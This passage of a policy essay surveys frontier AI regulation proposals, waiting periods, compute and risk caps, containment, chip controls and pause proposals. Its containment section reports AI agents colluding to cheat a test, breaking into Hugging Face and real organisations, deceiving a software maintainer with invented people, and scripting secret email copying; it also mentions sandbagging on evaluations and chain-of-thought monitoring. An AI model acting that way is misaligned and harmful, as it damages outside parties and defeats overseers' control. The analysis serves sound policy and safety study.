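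A size threshold addresses much of this complaint. The June draft bill applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would have exempted start-ups. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on it, and one with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05%. The burden would fall most heavily on mid-sized developers that might otherwise catch up with the leaders. Thresholds also leave some dangers unregulated, because people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

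Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion of the AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to people who think the companies invented the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the companies' leaders issued the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders' warnings are sincere, but they could still write rules that suit their own businesses.

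Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for concern. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay and suggests writing the bill it describes to see whether Anthropic supports it. If he is right about the October draft, the greater risk is that large companies get rules too weak to restrain them, which is almost the reverse of what Sacks fears.

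Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of an approval regime. Liability needs no new agency and puts the cost on whoever causes the harm. But a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more. Amodei wants both. Under his proposal, federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and a company that followed those rules could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care.

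### The power to block a model

Amodei wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, internal use and frontier training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He also asks for a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. Export controls are also a doubtful basis for stopping a training run inside the country, because Congress designed them to govern what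 leaves it.

It is uncertain how much the government could do under existing law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, claims that the government could already make companies slow down with almost no preparation. But the project concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that an agency with the power to compel audits may too. A company ordered to stop training would have a lot of money at stake, and so a strong reason to challenge the order in court. The order would be much harder to challenge if a statute specified the power and the conditions for using it.

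Those conditions could make the power nearly useless. The FRONTIER Act's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" is close to the one Bullock criticises in the October draft. A model that could help build a dangerous successor within a year may pose a severe risk that is not yet imminent, so the government would have to wait until it had very little time to respond. Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" would allow earlier action but gives courts less guidance, so Congress would need to define it, for example by listing the model abilities that qualify.

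Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that any such standard can work. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so a regulator who judges models one by one will give companies "a stamp of approval" while they continue dangerously. This objection is strong if the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, because a model whose danger is unknown would then be allowed. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, the same uncertainty would block it, and regulation can stop development even though nobody voted for a halt.

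### From the employees' letter to a speed limit

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed, in which people disagreed about when pacing would be wise and even whether to prepare for it. He says many became far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face break-in emerged.

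Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for this, and the Hugging Face incident did little economic harm.

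Amodei also said he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so nobody could have made good use of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is close to Bostrom's for pausing late, and it requires him to show that companies would spend the time on safety.

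Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step could conflict with US antitrust law, which generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A court might treat an agreement to delay better models as such a restriction. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but companies could still refuse to cooperate. A limit written into law would bind every company, including those that refuse, without requiring an agreement among them.

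By November Amodei was asking for a law that would impose a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before companies could use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would stay involved in development and have time for more tests. Anthropic's own 14-day trial starts when training ends. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

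### How much a waiting period would slow AI down

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, says Amodei's waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. He thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer waiting period in August. Under its proposal, companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

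A simple model shows how much the length matters. Suppose AI does all the research, and capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the newest model that the company may use, which is *L* months old:

d*C*/d*t* = *aC*(*t* − *L*)

Capability then grows exponentially at a rate *r* that satisfies *r* = *ae*<sup>−*rL*</sup>. The table sets *a* so that capability doubles every four months when there is no wait.

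| Wait after training | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 64-fold |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 48-fold |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 25-fold |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 18-fold |
| Nine months | 8.4 months | 7-fold |

Anthropic's 14 days make little difference in this model. The wait that Amodei wants in law has a real effect, but capability still grows about twentyfold in two years. Yoon is therefore right that a fixed wait slows the loop without breaking it, though he understates how much a long wait could slow it. The figures probably overstate the effect of waiting, because human researchers and older tools would keep working in the meantime. They also leave out any tendency for research to get harder.

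Making developers wait before using a model for research slows progress more when AI is improving quickly. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will be rapid can accept the rule, expecting it to cause little delay. The rule would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get to use a model before its developer could use it for research, so society would see sooner what was coming.

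Enforcement would be harder than counting days, because an auditor would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. An exemption for safety research is sensible in principle, but a company could label other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would drop its exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse. Amodei's wording has another loophole, because a developer could improve its models in many small steps, none of which made them "significantly" more capable.

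### Limits on computing power

The age rule is one of four options that the AI Futures Project proposed. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve customers and to leave any surplus idle. This would make frontier training impossible, although companies might stockpile training data beforehand and engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The project proposes the ban as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

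The second option lets some development continue. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% would, so in effect a tenth of the company's computing power would still go towards progress. This option is far cheaper for the company than the first because it would keep most of its revenue.

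A developer could abuse the customers' share by selling computing power to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and then sells the data back. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It would also have auditors check how companies use their machines, though protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

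To prevent abuse of the safety share, the project proposes that companies publish the code and results of everything they do with that 25%. A regulator would find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capability research, since much research is both. Under the publication rule, a company that used the share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would keep their best code and methods out of research they had to publish, so others might learn little about their most advanced models from the results. The project suggests a trial at 5%, with some exceptions for secrets, before raising the share.

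The project acknowledges a deeper weakness in fixed shares. Most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, but it would be most valuable when they are strong enough both to be dangerous and to help with safety research. Regulators could adjust the shares as capabilities rise, but companies might then make their models underperform on the tests. The project thinks evaluators could detect this by training a model further on the test tasks to bring out hidden abilities.

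The project recommends only one of the two middle options, compute shares or the age rule. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should start by about the time the automated coder arrives. They disagree on whether it should start now, though all favour a moderate trial.

### A cap on assessed risk

The project's fourth and ideal option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require companies to keep that chance below, say, 1% a month. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on risk would also give companies a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design.

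The 1% comes from an illustrative calculation. At full speed, the step from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap is meant to reduce that chance to about 40%. With three companies there are 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk *x*, then

1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>54</sup> = 0.4

which gives *x* = 0.94%, or roughly 1%. Dividing 40% by 54 gives 0.74%, slightly too low, because it ignores the fact that a takeover can happen only once. The footnote attached to the project's figure does not show this calculation. It discusses when a takeover becomes irreversible, and suggests early signs such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data centre.

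The calculation uses the length of the transition at full speed, but pacing is meant to lengthen the transition. If the transition took 30 months and each company used its full 1% monthly allowance, the total risk would be 60%, not 40%. Five companies over 18 months would also bring it to 60%. A monthly cap for each company therefore limits the danger to the public only if the regulator also sets a total for the whole industry and divides it among the companies, reducing each company's share when another joins.

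Even a 1% risk is extraordinarily high to permit for an event that could kill everyone. AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. The project defends the 1% figure as roughly what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

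It is doubtful that anyone can measure such a risk. Two assessors could see the same evidence and estimate 0.9% and 3%, and there are no past takeovers to show which of them is better calibrated. METR's published reviews contain no numerical estimate. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. A rule on compute shares is cruder, but it treats all companies alike and a breach is easier to prove. Westover and Sheffield's objection to judging models one by one is also a strong objection to the option their own organisation considers ideal.

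### OpenAI's thresholds and the trouble with perplexity

In its November essay, OpenAI set out two principles. The first is a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is proof of sufficient safeguards at each new capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

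To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, the perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

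A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it guessed at random among ten options. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect. Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it on fresh text without writing new exam questions, and because it tends to fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more data.

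OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but the number depends partly on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a passage, *e*<sup>−2,600</sup>. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, their perplexities are 7.4 and 13.5. Measuring per character would solve this problem, but the result would still depend on which text is used. A model can do well on a passage it saw in training, and one that predicts novels well may not be the best at predicting computer code.

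A more serious difficulty is that much of what makes recent models dangerous is added after pretraining. Developers train them further to complete long tasks, connect them to tools and let them do more computation before answering. This can make a model much better at breaking into a computer network without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is also of little help in applying OpenAI's first principle. Even small language models beat people at guessing the next token, so no perplexity score marks human intelligence, and a limit "relative to people" would need another measure.

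OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting the standards will take judgement. It has begun to publish its own perplexity over time, so outsiders can follow the trend, but they can compare it with another company's only if both measure perplexity on the same text with the same method. The essay gives no threshold, and does not say who would set one or what would happen to a company that crossed it without permission.

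InfoCom describes Amodei's fifth principle as a power to block training or deployment when capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, but those limits, too, still need numbers. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control of AI. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak's approach works only if something limits how fast AI improves, but he has no good way to choose that limit or make companies obey it. A waiting period may be an easier limit to start with, because a legislature can set its length even if scientists haven't agreed on how to measure intelligence.

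### What Congress was considering

Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were the main bipartisan bills. The Sanders–Casar bill, which went furthest, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Zvi lists three further bills that Amodei wants passed, all meant to tighten controls on chips and related equipment. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January.

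Democrats will then control both houses. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said in November that AI would be a top priority. Of two academics who spoke to Stanton, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes. The other, Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the results of doing nothing and may cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a strict bill would need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

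Congress may trade away state AI laws to get a federal law signed. A president who would veto strict federal rules might sign weaker ones that stopped states from adding their own, much as the industry's October draft would have done. Amodei and Zvi both oppose that trade where frontier safety is concerned. If Congress made it, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose their force before any federal agency had the power to replace them.

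## Containing AI systems and their spread

A company that has to test a dangerous model, or hold it back for 90 days, must be able to contain it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that AI agents under test had acted against real organisations outside the test. Governments that want to limit who has a dangerous capability face a related problem, because a rival can get it by buying chips or by stealing or copying a model.

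### Isolation, restricted access and staged release

Engineers isolate a model by running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which programs it can run and what it can reach. They give it only the files, passwords and connections its task requires. They also monitor it, often with a second model that reads its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Developers can also limit who uses a model through staged release. They give it to their own staff first, then to a few trusted partners and then to the public, and they can stop at any stage.

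These restrictions make a model less useful. An agent without internet access can't download the tools it needs, and one that asks permission for every step saves little time. Evaluators also often switch off the protections that ordinary customers would encounter, because they want to know what a model could do for a skilled criminal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test of this kind in July. It asked agents to break into software, and each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents took the test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that an agent had created, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

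According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They were trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents had a cheat that worked for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they were trying to get past.

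The difficulty of the test contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. Some agents had already declined to take part in July, and wrote that the others' actions were unethical.

This is the strongest evidence so far that isolation can fail, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and thought it was closed. It is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because OpenAI had left out the protections that surround its commercial products. In a later experiment, its standard ChatGPT set-up made the models up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, or better. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.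 But the company made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

The people who could have stopped the agents did not know what the agents were doing. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI discovered what was happening after an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says OpenAI lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure. A United Nations panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI could stop its agents once it had noticed them, so its control depended on how quickly it noticed.

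Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the first signs in May and nearly all of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

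OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software that a model had put online ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest incident was in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

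In these cases, a barrier that everyone assumed was there did not exist. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, so machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. The models had also been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Anthropic reasonably calls this mainly an operational failure, but the models also responded badly to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then persuaded itself that they were not. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

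The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused.

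These percentages do not show how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The runs were also not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, and does not yet know to what extent the agents believed the people they were deceiving were part of the exercise. No agent had been told to deceive people, and bad prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the instructions were correct.

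### Rules for tests and internal use

A law on releases would not have covered any of these tests. An easy remedy would be to require developers to monitor their tests as closely as their products, and to switch off a protection only if the test requires it to be off. OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in all training and testing where its stronger models use tools. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and its evaluators must now justify internet access.

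Banning realistic tests would probably be a mistake, because governments would then learn less about what criminals could do with the same models. Limiting in advance what an agent can reach would be better. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were part of the exercise. Clear instructions are worth giving, but AISI draws the sounder lesson that containment should not depend on a model respecting its boundaries.

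Investigators also need better records. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures are so far apart that they almost certainly cover different things, so a reporting law would need to define an incident. Reliable records would also help show when AI was not to blame. After a series of American computer failures in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible.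 IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found no evidence for this, and investigations pointed to ordinary faults such as a software bug.

Better security may not be enough as agents improve. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. At least one smaller warning has followed. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

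### Controlling the spread of chips

To limit who can build frontier models, governments have concentrated on chips, because few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips with the equipment that countries control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

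The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) made it easier to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 by judging applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The November rule on remote computing tightened the controls again. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) explains that until then, a Chinese company could get around the controls by renting American chips through the cloud, because the rules covered only physical exports.

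The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the rule's limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one data centre or a group of linked ones. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 750 chips would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The largest training runs of 2026 probably exceeded that threshold several hundredfold. The limit should therefore prevent a company from training a frontier model on chips rented at one site, but it allows plenty of smaller work, such as adapting someone else's model.

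Companies can also hide who they are or where the chips end up. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a new Commerce Department rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Enforcement can be slow. In 2024, more than two years before it issued the rule, the department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

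Even well-enforced controls may lose their effect because they give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Belfield also concedes that controls on computing power would matter much less if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to train large models across many small sites.

### Weights, outputs and access

Export controls on chips cannot stop a thief from taking a finished model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for weights, the top two of which are meant to stop states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Companies have since tightened their security, and OpenAI has further restricted access to its weights since July.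 An AI agent with administrator access to its developer's computers poses the same kind of risk as a dishonest employee.

Governments have done less to protect model weights than to control chips. BIS's January 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, placed an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

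A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can forbid this in its terms of service, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's chain of thought. But it can't hide the answers from people who pay for them, and a rival can spread its questions over many accounts.

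Restricting a model to selected partners does more to prevent distillation, and it keeps the model away from ordinary criminals. If the partners maintain important software, they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a model as good. But a company or government then decides who gets to defend themselves first, and it is less likely to choose a small hospital than a large bank.

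### How long a lead lasts

Any such head start ends when others catch up. Epoch AI estimates the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, and AISI puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Amodei says American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

These figures are hard to reconcile, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Benchmarks may overstate how well trailing developers are doing, since they can train for widely used tests. American companies may also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. But Amodei's figure is an executive's judgement, and he uses the American lead to argue for tighter chip controls.

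A developer with a lead can slow down for a limited time without being overtaken. If it is six months ahead and its rivals keep their speed, it can pause for at most six months before they catch up. Slowing down instead of stopping does not increase the total delay. At half speed, the developer would be caught after 12 months, having made six months of progress, so it would again have delayed its models by six months. In general, a leader that is *L* months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction *s* is caught after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, having given up *L* months of progress. If the waiting periods that Amodei wants stopped all progress while they lasted, three of 60 days or two of 90 would use up a six-month lead.

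The AI Futures Project points out that rivals would not keep their speed, because slower leaders leave them less to copy. How much this helps depends on the share *k* of the rivals' progress that comes from copying. If the leader pauses but keeps selling its existing models, rivals can continue to learn from them, though with less and less benefit as they catch up. If that benefit shrinks in proportion to the gap, the lead lasts

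(*L*/*k*) ln[1/(1 − *k*)]

months. If the leader also cuts off all access to its models, the rivals lose the benefit at once and the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *k*) months. The table below assumes that half of their progress comes from copying, which is a guess.

| Lead at the start | Rivals copy nothing | Half from copying, models still on sale | Half from copying, access cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
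| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16.6 months | 24 months |

Limits on spread can therefore double how long a lead lasts, but in this example only if the leader also gives up its customers, which few companies would do voluntarily. Chip controls help by slowing the rivals' own progress. If they slowed it by a quarter and the rivals copied nothing, a six-month lead would last eight months, though theft of the leader's model could end it in a day.

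The politics of a slowdown are less favourable than the arithmetic. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep the American lead over China. A Chinese spokesman dismissed the calls to slow down as fearmongering. John Strand, who owns a security company, argued that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. That is true of a long slowdown, but the leader can slow down alone for a few months. It can use up its lead only once, which strengthens Bostrom's case for pausing late.

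### The dispute over limiting spread

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued for containment in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He defines containment as a society's technical, legal and cultural means of controlling a technology, including the ability to shut it down. He accepts that nearly every useful technology has spread as it became cheaper, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. But he thinks societies have to try to contain AI and synthetic biology, because small groups could soon use them to do enormous damage. He thinks chip controls would allow more time for safety research, audits and treaties. He also fears that frightened governments could put everyone under surveillance.

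The history Suleyman recounts is the best argument against him, because it gives little reason to expect AI to be another exception. His definition of containment is also so broad that it covers almost any policy, and it does not help a government with limited time decide what to do first.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a more specific plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want states to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and to protect model weights, so that terrorists get neither. They rely on deterrence to restrain rival states. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. Every government would expect this, so none should try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,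 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists in rough form. They suggest that governments make it more stable by being clear about how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. Hendrycks has since called for a pause.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government following this plan would have to strike first because of what it thinks a rival is about to build. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up research there, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. The two halves of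 the plan also conflict, because a data centre well protected against thieves is harder to sabotage.

A defender of the plan could reply that a threat can deter without being certain, and that fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give them a more attractive reason, since a country could import advanced chips only if its regulation of frontier AI met international standards. But he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and the offer will be worth little to China if it can make its own chips by then.

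Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose trying to prevent AI's spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. In their view, trying to enforce limits would also concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared when the limits failed. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening defenses where attacks land. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, while a model asked for a polite business email often has no information about how the email will be used. They also note that automated tools for finding software flaws have helped defenders.

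The AISI incident gives them some support. An alert volunteer stopped the malicious code, and another member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it in a secure environment. AISI recommends ordinary good cybersecurity practice as the most effective response. But it says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

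The objection that limits concentrate power is hard to answer, especially when the rules last. The objection that limits fail applies mainly to rules meant to be permanent, because a temporary limit can succeed if defenders use the time to build resilience. The time they need depends on the danger. Engineers can fix a serious flaw in widely used software within weeks, so a lag of four to seven months is useful if somebody is ready to start. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to develop and authorise, which was exceptionally fast. A developer therefore has a much stronger reason never to publish a model's weights if it discovers that the model can help people make biological weapons.

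## Pausing or stopping development

People who think safety research needs years consider a lead of a few months too short, so they want a stop that binds a developer's rivals as well. Their proposals range from a six-month break to a halt that could last decades, and "pause" can mean any of them.

### Four proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than a thousand people, including AI researchers and Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped. A fixed pause is easy to specify, but it ends whether or not anyone has made AI safer, and it may not interrupt much. OpenAI's chief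 executive, Sam Altman, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so it could probably have complied with little disruption.

A conditional pause begins only when a model is found to be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research and tell the other developers, who would pause too. They would resume after they had studied the danger and met a safety standard. Sceptics can accept this more easily because developers give up almost nothing as long as their models pass, but it works only if the tests detect the danger. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

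The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would decide when these conditions had been met. It also covers only superintelligence, though a government would have to stop some earlier work to be sure of preventing it.

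*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international halt that could last for decades. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group.

| Proposal | What stops | When it starts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | Time, after at least six months |
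| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Some research at all participating companies | A model fails a test | The developers meet a safety standard |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | At once | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | The treaty enters into force | The United States and China agree that the danger is under control |

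### How MIRI's halt would work

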